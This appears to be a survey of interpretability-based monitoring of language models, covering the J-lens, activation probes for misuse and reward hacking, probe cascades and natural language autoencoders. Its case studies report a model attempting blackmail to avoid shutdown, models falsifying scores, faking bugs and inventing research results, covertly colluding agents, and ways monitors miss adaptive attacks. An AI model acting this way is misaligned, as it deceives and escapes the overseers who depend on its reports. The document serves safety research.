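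A model can also use a single concept in the J-space for several purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes asking Claude for France's capital, language, continent and currency. The same France-to-China swap changed all four answers, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

The systematic version of this test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, gave less consistent results. It used four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%). Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, while number swaps never did. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been faint in the reading beforehand. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a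 form that does not match any single number word.

### What the model does without it

Some of the model's processing doesn't use the J-space, even when the relevant word is there. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its example of a famous author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect when a French sentence interrupted the text.

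Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the reading about equally often in every kind of task, but swapping it reliably changed the answers only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. A developer therefore cannot tell from the reading alone whether a word in it is influencing the model's behaviour in a given task.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 used information that did not appear in the J-space. It continued passages with fixed line widths and broke its lines in roughly the right places, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the reading. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the model's answer. The pattern held across 11 passages, so an empty reading does not show that a model lacks the information.

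In the broadest test, the researchers ablated the 10 most active J-lens vectors at each token, across a band of middle layers. They spared the vectors for any word among the model's top ten predictions for the next token, so that the ablation would disrupt its reasoning without simply blocking its answer. The version that covered the most layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero.

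The damage was uneven across 14 other, overlapping tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage, but fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on summarising, translating and writing sonnets. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that writing down the steps means the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. If that is right, a model that writes less of its reasoning should keep more of it in the J-space, where the J-lens might find it. The method would then become more useful as written reasoning becomes less informative.

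### The blackmail test

In the best-known safety example, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant at an invented company. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to switch the model off later that day. Before the model wrote anything, its readings contained "leverage" and "black" (the first token of "blackmail") at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. They also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as staged.

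Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected what the model did. They chose 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ablated their J-lens vectors throughout the middle layers. They then ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs where the model's reasoning stated that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
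| Runs where the model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

In most ablated runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But the original result of zero out of 180 made the model look safer than it was.

How the ablation had this effect is less certain. A J-lens vector makes its word more likely to appear in the output, so removing these 28 vectors also keeps words like "scenario" out of the model's written reasoning. Some of the blackmail may have happened because the model could no longer write that it was in a test, even if it still represented this elsewhere. The ablated runs were also compared only with unedited runs. A separate set of runs with the vectors for 28 unrelated words ablated would have shown how much of the change came from general disruption.

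### Cases from audits

In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, one task asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-lens reading as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared at the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the invented data plausible. But it could also have been a word the model was preparing to write, since the J-lens lists words that a model may be about to say. A text monitor would have caught the edit itself, but the reading adds some evidence that the model represented the edit as manipulation when it made it.

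In another task, Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. It failed, then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the reading at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

A case from Opus 4.5 shows how a reading can change the interpretation of a suspicious answer. An auditing program gave the model fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and misled the user by reporting research progress that it had made up. The text alone looks like simple fabrication, but the reading at the search results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions or false information in material that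 a model reads), which suggests a reason for its answer.

Researchers picked out these cases and interpreted the words by hand. The cases don't show how often "manipulation" or "fake" appears when a model is doing nothing wrong, so they provide neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

### Models with known faults

Model organisms make a fairer test because researchers know what is wrong with them. One learned to cheat on coding tasks by reward hacking, then began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic says its training led it to write subtly sabotaged code. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function that checks credit card numbers. They counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were among the top ten in the reading at the start of its response. These words were common in the model organism's readings and almost absent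 from those of an unmodified model.

The suspicious words seem to reflect the model's exposure to cheating as well as a habit of cheating. The model first learned from invented documents describing how to cheat, then learned to cheat itself while practising on coding tasks, and finally had safety training. The words were already common after the documents alone. Practice made the signal stronger, and safety training made it weaker. The signal was clearest when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I", and fainter over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote freely.

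Another model organism had learned to exploit supposed biases in the automated graders used in training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this aim from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings on all kinds of prompts, even a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model's readings on any prompt, and the logit lens found neither in the model organism. The result is impressive because nobody had trained the method on the fault, although a deliberately planted fault may leave a stronger trace than one that develops by accident.

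### A simple score for evaluation awareness

The paper's closest thing to a working monitor is a score for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. The score is the average log-probability that the J-lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". Gurnee and colleagues compared it with results from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that turns activations into text descriptions. The NLA method had flagged 198 points in audit transcripts where the model seemed to recognise a test without saying so. The J-lens score separated these from 594 unflagged points with an AUROC of 0.853.

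That figure measures agreement between two methods for reading activations, and both could make the same mistake. Other checks are more independent. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. But only 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, so a single threshold would not cleanly separate tests from real work. The researchers call the score a proof of concept and expect it to improve with more words and a language model to filter out innocent uses of them.

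### Stated limits

The most basic limit is the vocabulary, because a concept gets a J-lens vector only if its name is a single token. "Blackmail" therefore appears as "black", and a reader has to recognise "prompt" and "injection" as parts of one idea. Gurnee and colleagues tried building vectors for about 12,700 common words from the model's activations just before it would produce each one. This extension showed "blackmail" as a whole word and performed much better on long words. However, it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

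Even a correct list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", may not show how the model relates them. This mattered when the researchers gave an automated auditor J-lens readings and asked it to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor with NLA descriptions on four transcripts and worse on two. In one of those two, the model had seen a formula that rewarded even numbers and then answered 42 when a user asked for an odd number. Words such as "reward" and "contestant" left the auditor unsure what the model had been doing, and it scored 4.5 out of 10, compared with 10 with NLA descriptions. The comparison favours the NLA because the correct answers came from earlier NLA findings.

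The noise in early layers may arise because the model has not yet formed concepts that it could put into words, or because the averaged Jacobian is too crude to read them so far from the final layer. Some readings in the middle layers also make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

The lens is also incomplete. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that it favours features along which, roughly, a small change grows strongly and consistently as it passes through the model. They found that the lens identifies such features in open models better than standard methods do. By the same reasoning, it should be worse at finding a concept whose effects are weak or vary with context, even if that concept matters in one dangerous situation. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space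 would be sufficient. They warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might not use the J-space, just as Claude's line-breaking does not.

### Results on open models

Anthropic released code for the J-lens so outsiders could test it on models they can inspect. It also published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

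In a newsletter article, *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel reports that he found no clear division into early, middle and late layers when he ran Anthropic's code on open-weight models. He also points out that the logit lens already captures much of the structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree about the logit lens, though they found it less reliable, and they acknowledge that they chose the late boundary after looking at the data. Hoel's objections weaken the case for a distinct workspace more than they weaken the results of the swaps, because whether a swap works doesn't depend on how neatly the layers divide. But a developer should not assume that the useful layers in Claude are also the useful layers in another model.

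The most direct test of the J-lens as a detector on open models concerns secret cooperation between AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) used a benchmark in which four agents work on a task together and, in some runs, two of them have private instructions to work against it. They read the activations of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, just before each colluding agent replied. Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared for 86 of 100 colluding agents, and for 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions.

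An alarm based on this reading would catch 86% of colluders, but it would also flag 33% of honest agents, which is far too many for most purposes. Remorse alone would cause fewer false alarms, since it appeared for only 3 honest agents, but it appeared for just 51 colluders and would miss about half of them.

Molinari and Bettineschi also repeated the swap experiment in a card game, where one agent used innocent-sounding remarks to tell another whether the count of the remaining cards was negative, neutral or "hot". Swapping "Negative" and "HOT" in the receiving agent's activations made it read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. As a control, they swapped random pairs of words at the same strength, which had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model decodes the hidden signal through these representations, and that the method works outside Claude.

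They then developed a detection score that does not depend on a list of suspicious words. To compute it, they find concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the other agents, and average these over the conversation. They flag the pair with the highest score. Averaged over four open models, the score reached an AUROC of 0.921 on the main scenarios without labelled examples, while a probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.993.

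The score relies on honest agents having similar jobs. In other scenarios, the agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, and the monitor could observe each agent only once. Honest reviewers shared concepts that the developer did not, and the score's AUROC fell to 0.519, close to guessing. The probe also did worse, but still reached 0.729.

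## Probes: classifiers trained on internal activity

The probe in Molinari and Bettineschi's tests beat the score that needed no labels. Developers who can get labels usually train a probe, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of how theirs work.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

To build a probe, researchers collect examples that people or a language model have labelled as harmful or harmless. They run each example through the model they want to monitor and store the activations, often from one layer near the middle. Then they train a small classifier on the stored activations, leaving the model unchanged. The model already computes these activations in live use, so the probe adds little computation.

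A linear probe multiplies an activation x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The weights are a direction, like the difference of means, but training chooses them by trial and correction. The penalty for each example is −log p if it is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. If w·x + b is 2 for a harmful example, p is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it is −2, p is 0.12 and the penalty is 2.13, so training adjusts the weights to raise w·x + b.

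The developer then sets the threshold using examples that were not in the training data. If the probe's score crosses the threshold, the system can block the response, alert a person or send the conversation to a monitor that uses more compute. The probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so a new version of the model may need a new probe.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A prompt has one activation per token, but the developer needs one score for the whole prompt. The rule for combining them, called pooling, turns out to matter a great deal. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the activation at token j. The mean linear probe averages the token scores:

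score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and a passage of 20 tokens asks for help with an attack. The probe gives each of those 20 tokens a score of 5 and every other token −1, and the threshold is 0. The mean is

(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.988,

so the probe misses the request. In a prompt of only 100 tokens, the same passage would bring the mean to 0.2 and trigger an alarm.

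Taking the maximum solves this problem, since the highest token score is 5 however long the prompt is. But it also gives long harmless prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. The rate would be 9.5% for 10,000 tokens, and a false alarm would be almost certain for a million.

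In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed a compromise, the moving-average probe. They trained an ordinary mean probe but, in use, kept a running average that favours recent tokens and took its highest value:

mⱼ = α(w·xⱼ) + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁, with m₀ = 0

score = maxⱼ mⱼ

With α at 0.5, each new token's score makes up half of the average. In the example, the average rises from −1 to 2 at the first harmful token, then to 3.5 and 4.25, and ends very close to 5. A single stray token with a score of 5 would raise it only to 2. In their tests on requests about biological weapons, the moving-average probe performed between two dedicated classifiers that used about 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. The mean probe did worse than a classifier that used 0.6%.

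An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It first passes each token's activation through a small neural network, producing yⱼ. Each head h has a learned query vector qₕ, which determines the token's weight, and a learned value vector vₕ, which determines its score.

score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

This is still an average, so a long prompt can dilute the harmful tokens' effect on the score. Suppose the probe has one head, and the query gives harmful tokens a result 3 higher than it gives other tokens. Each harmful token then gets e³, or about 20 times, the weight of another token. In a 200-token prompt, the 20 harmful tokens receive 69% of the weight, and the score is about 3.1. In the 10,000-token prompt, they receive 4%, and the score is about −0.8.

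MultiMax replaces each head's average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Different heads can respond to different signs of harm, but like any design that takes a maximum, this one is prone to false alarms on long harmless text. Another design averages scores within short windows and uses the highest average. With ten-token windows, the harmful passage in the example still scores 5, while a window with a single 5 among harmless tokens averages −0.4 and causes no alarm.

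The best rule depends on what the developer wants to detect. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The attention probe and two others that used every token did best. Taking the maximum worked well mainly on one set of medical texts, perhaps because a few words in those texts reveal the stakes. A probe that used only the last token consistently did badly.

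### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In the most detailed public study of pooling, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both sound like ordinary programmers. The probes read only users' messages, not the model's replies.

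The training set was small, with 3,175 examples of short prompts and conversations of several turns. For validation, which they used to choose thresholds, the researchers took short attacks and short harmless prompts. The test set covered those kinds of data and four that were absent from training:

- long harmless prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens
- long prompts with an attack request placed before, after or among large amounts of code
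- attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards)
- attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets. The same kind of data often came from different sources in different sets. For example, harmless training traffic came from one Google product and harmless test traffic from another.

The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless question about security less heavily than a missed attack. The table shows results for seven probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to act as a text monitor.

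| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Detection, short attacks | Detection, long attacks | Detection, rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 86.3% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 88.6% | 98.3% | 85.9% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 12.1% | 56.6% | 3.53% |
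| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 84.7% | 99.6% | 55.2% | 5.35% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 57.5% | 2.64% |
| Design found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 90.3% | 95.2% | 72.4% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 90.6% | 98.7% | 64.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 79.4% | 2.04% |

The probes fail on long prompts in the ways the arithmetic predicts. The mean probe catches 86.3% of short attacks but less than 1% of long ones, and the attention probe drops from 90.0% to 12.1%. The moving average and MultiMax catch nearly all the long attacks, but also flag 13.6% and 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. A variant of MultiMax with more heads flags 82% of them. Taking the best ten-token window keeps most of the detection rate with far fewer false alarms, so the researchers used this design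 in their further experiments.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it was 22 times as expensive because activations for a million-token prompt take up so much memory. Probes with better pooling did nearly as well when trained only on short examples. On public datasets with similar training and test data, the plain attention probe did about as well as any other design, so its trouble with Gemini seems to come from the change in length rather than a general weakness.

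Conversations that become malicious over several turns were harder to detect. The chosen probe missed 26% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The training mixture contained only 41 such attacks, which may be part of the reason.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. They report a weighted error of 2.50% for one probe, a variant of the windowed design, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet they write that this probe outperforms all the language models they tested. The error bars are wide, so it is fairer to call the probe comparable to these models, and the differences among the best probes are not statistically significant either.

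The researchers report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. The chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that had gone through only one round of automated rewriting. Google DeepMind nevertheless used the findings to add probes for cyber misuse to its public Gemini products. A monitor that takes little compute and catches most unsophisticated attempts is still useful if the developer doesn't rely on it to stop determined attackers.

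### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A developer can combine a probe and a language model in a cascade, where the probe scores everything and the language model examines only some of the cases. The Gemini version has two thresholds. The system raises no alarm for scores below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for scores above the upper one, and lets Gemini 2.5 Flash decide the cases in between.

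In the study's headline result, about 8% of cases go to the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although an appendix gives a figure of about 3% for the same setting. Combining the probe with Gemini produced a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. The gain probably comes from the two monitors making different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini, but Gemini did much better than the probe on the rewritten attacks.

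The researchers also report a cascade that beats Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. This is hard to reconcile with the 8% figure, because reading 8% of equally long prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as reading them all. The lower cost may come from a cascade that passes on fewer cases.

McKenzie and colleagues had found a similar benefit the year before. They sent the cases with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged the two monitors' scores. This combination performed better than either monitor alone for the same amount of compute, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. Alone, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. Neither is good enough to interrupt users automatically, but the probe used about a millionth of the compute and would work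 as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to a second check. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run also improved it significantly.

In some cascades, later stages can lose detections but not add any. If the probe passes on 95% of attacks and the second monitor catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about 90%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who tested cascades of this kind, warned that an attacker who can reliably get a low score from the probe never reaches the second, better monitor. They did not test any of their classifiers against attackers who were trying to beat them.

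### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic did run that kind of test on its next system, which protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of the model and scores each token as the model writes, so the system can stop a response partway through.

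Training a probe to score a response as it unfolds is difficult when each conversation has only one label. If two conversations begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training penalises the probe whichever way it scores the shared opening, which pushes that score towards a useless 50%. The researchers instead weighted each token's penalty by the exponential of its current score. If one token scores −3 and another scores 3, the first receives only about 0.25% of the weight. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless, but it is still penalised heavily for any confident alarm in a harmless conversation. The researchers also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training to limit the effect of any one odd token.

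They compared this probe, trained on Claude Sonnet 4, with two separate language-model classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

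A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores worked better than either score alone, and better than combining the two language-model classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which inflates the results a little, but equal weights did almost as well. The errors of the probe and the Haiku classifier also overlapped less than those of the two language-model classifiers.

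In the final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Over a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The next table compares this system with the earlier ones.

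| System | Cost relative to the first system | High-risk weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

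Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk weakness, defined as an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions. None found a method that worked on all eight.

The cascade with a probe clearly provides similar protection with much less compute, about a fortieth of what the single classifier uses and an eighth of what the earlier cascade uses. The evidence that it resists attacks better is weaker. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two finds, so finding only one could easily be chance. The refusal rate is lower than the oldest system's but slightly higher than the earlier cascade's.

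### Long sessions with agents

Agents that use tools can work for hours, and a harmful step may make sense only in light of much earlier messages. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for this setting at Reflection AI, the developer of the Beam model. Their recurrent probe keeps a small running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so each score depends on both the current activation and what came before.

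They also had a language model divide each session into requests, actions and explanations and label each one separately, which produced over a million labelled segments for training. This helped the probe tell a harmful request from the harmless refusal that followed. Labelling whole sessions worked better for deciding only whether a session contained any harm.

The researchers set each monitor to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in the validation data. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful segments in the test data, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. It could learn how that procedure tends to label segments, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow.

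Results on other data were less one-sided. On single requests about cyberattacks, with both monitors on a stricter setting, the probe detected 67.6% and raised false alarms on 2.0% of harmless requests. Kimi K3 detected 57.6% but raised false alarms on only 0.13%, a trade-off many developers would prefer. The researchers also replayed attacks on Beam that an automated attacker had carried out. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt.

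Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed the model down. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam's output fell by 0.6% when the probe had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. A probe needs almost no computation, but the system still has to hold back each piece of text until the probe has scored it.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

The probes covered so far all target harmful requests or dangerous situations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) applies probes to reward hacking, a form of misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire sells monitoring and other interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

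The researchers tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. They found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They define reward hacking broadly, and their examples include models that reason about hidden tests or copy a remembered solution when told to solve the problem themselves. A narrower definition, such as tampering with the scoring program, would presumably give lower rates.

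Researchers took the difference of means between activations on simple, artificial code examples, then looked for the internet texts that most strongly matched this direction. One text described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described an image-processing model that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither text resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure and not just a style of programming. The result is weaker evidence that the model itself is cheating.

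Goodfire compared its probes with language models that read the chain of thought. It reports that the probes caught hacks these text monitors missed, and that they generalised well beyond their training data. That would make the probes a useful addition, but they could still be worse than the text monitors overall. False alarms need particular attention here because, if 96% of runs contain hacking, a monitor that flags every run will be right 96% of the time even though it can't tell which runs contain hacking.

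Goodfire proposes using the probes during training to pause runs or to find tasks that reward cheating, so developers can fix those tasks. This seems a sensible first use, since a false alarm in training wastes some effort but does not interrupt a customer.

### What interpretability contributes

Researchers can train a probe on a model without understanding how the model works, so it is unclear whether probes succeed because of interpretability or only because of ordinary machine learning.

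Several results favour ordinary machine learning. The improvements in the Gemini study came from pooling rules and varied data. An automated program found one of the best designs by trying about 2,500 variations and judging them only by their errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler ones. Sometimes activations may not be needed. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* presents nine tasks in analysing models' written reasoning. Probes often did better than prompted language models on unfamiliar data, but so did a method that only counts words.

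*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested what monitors gain from reading the original activations. In one task, a model judged who was in the wrong in a personal story after the user had hinted at an answer, and the monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's judgement. One monitor read the model's internal state from the original conversation. Others read its state after the researchers had paraphrased the story, changed the formatting or added an instruction, so they had no access to the computation that produced the judgement.

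The monitor with the original state reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, but its lead over the best alternative was never more than 0.014. Running similar text through the same model again would therefore recover most of what it detected. The lead was notably larger when paraphrasing the story changed the model's behaviour, which is where a rerun should be least informative. The result may not carry over to simple probes or long tasks, because these monitors were small add-ons to the model, more powerful than ordinary probes, and the model answered in one word without written reasoning. Even if it does, the original activations have a practical advantage, because the model has already computed them.

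Interpretability research produced evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, which gave developers a reason to expect that a linear classifier could find them. Anthropic says that its probes build on its interpretability research. Interpretability also provides ways to check a probe, such as steering along its direction or searching for matching texts, as Goodfire did. These checks don't improve a probe's score on a test set, but they can show that it has learned the wrong thing before it fails in use.

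For misuse, the ordinary explanation fits the evidence better. Companies can write or collect thousands of harmful requests and measure directly how well a probe detects new ones. Real examples of a model's own misbehaviour are scarcer, so developers may have to train a probe on artificial ones. Knowing what a direction represents is more valuable for detecting misbehaviour, because it gives some reason to trust the probe outside its training data.

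One result suggests that interpretability can also help directly with this problem. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes for finding personal information in text handled by AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features generalized from artificial to real data much better than other probes did. Personal information is fairly concrete, though, so success at detecting it is limited evidence that the same approach would work for deception or sabotage.

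## Turning internal activity into readable text

A probe detects only the property that someone chose and labelled in advance. The J-lens needs no labels, but it returns single words, and a person must work out how they fit together. Auditors often begin with only a strange transcript and a vague suspicion, so a tool that describes activations in sentences would help them. Anthropic published such a tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026.

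### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an NLA uses ordinary English instead of a learned dictionary of features.

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the target model, the model that researchers want to understand. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them in four repeated steps:

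1. They run the target model on ordinary text, take an activation from one layer (about two-thirds of the way through, for most of their Claude NLAs) and scale it to length 1.
2. They insert the activation into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, at a position where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, about 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation, reads the description without seeing the original text or activation. A learned conversion turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.
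4. They measure the error in the estimate. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to small errors, and it adjusts the reconstructor to make better estimates from them.

Untrained copies cannot do this, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. During the main training, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

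The verbalizer's reward is, apart from that penalty and a rescaling, the negative of the squared error:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. To report results, researchers compare the error with what they would get by always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

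FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose the only two activations are (1, 0), from a text about spiders, and (0, 1), from a text about bread. Predicting their average, (0.5, 0.5), for each gives a squared error of 0.5. If the NLA reconstructs them as (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each has a squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, so the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. Anthropic's NLAs typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

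### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The reward does not depend on whether the description is true. In the example, the verbalizer could write "bread" for the spider text and "spiders" for the bread text. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the FVE would still be 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one version of this problem, a hidden code in the wording of the descriptions. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a false description can pass this test too, because an error such as the swapped "bread" remains after translation.

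The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tests the problem. The team trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, the team told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. An AI judge then checked the NLAs' claims against the target model's input text.

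| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though almost nothing it wrote was true. One likely reason is that even its false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. The team trained another NLA on only the closing passage of each guess, which is about the last word, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. The false statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, like the swap of spiders and bread.

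Training removed statements that carried no information. In another run, the team added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every guess, and it disappeared from the verbalizer's descriptions within 100 rounds. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false claim can help if it changes with the activation.

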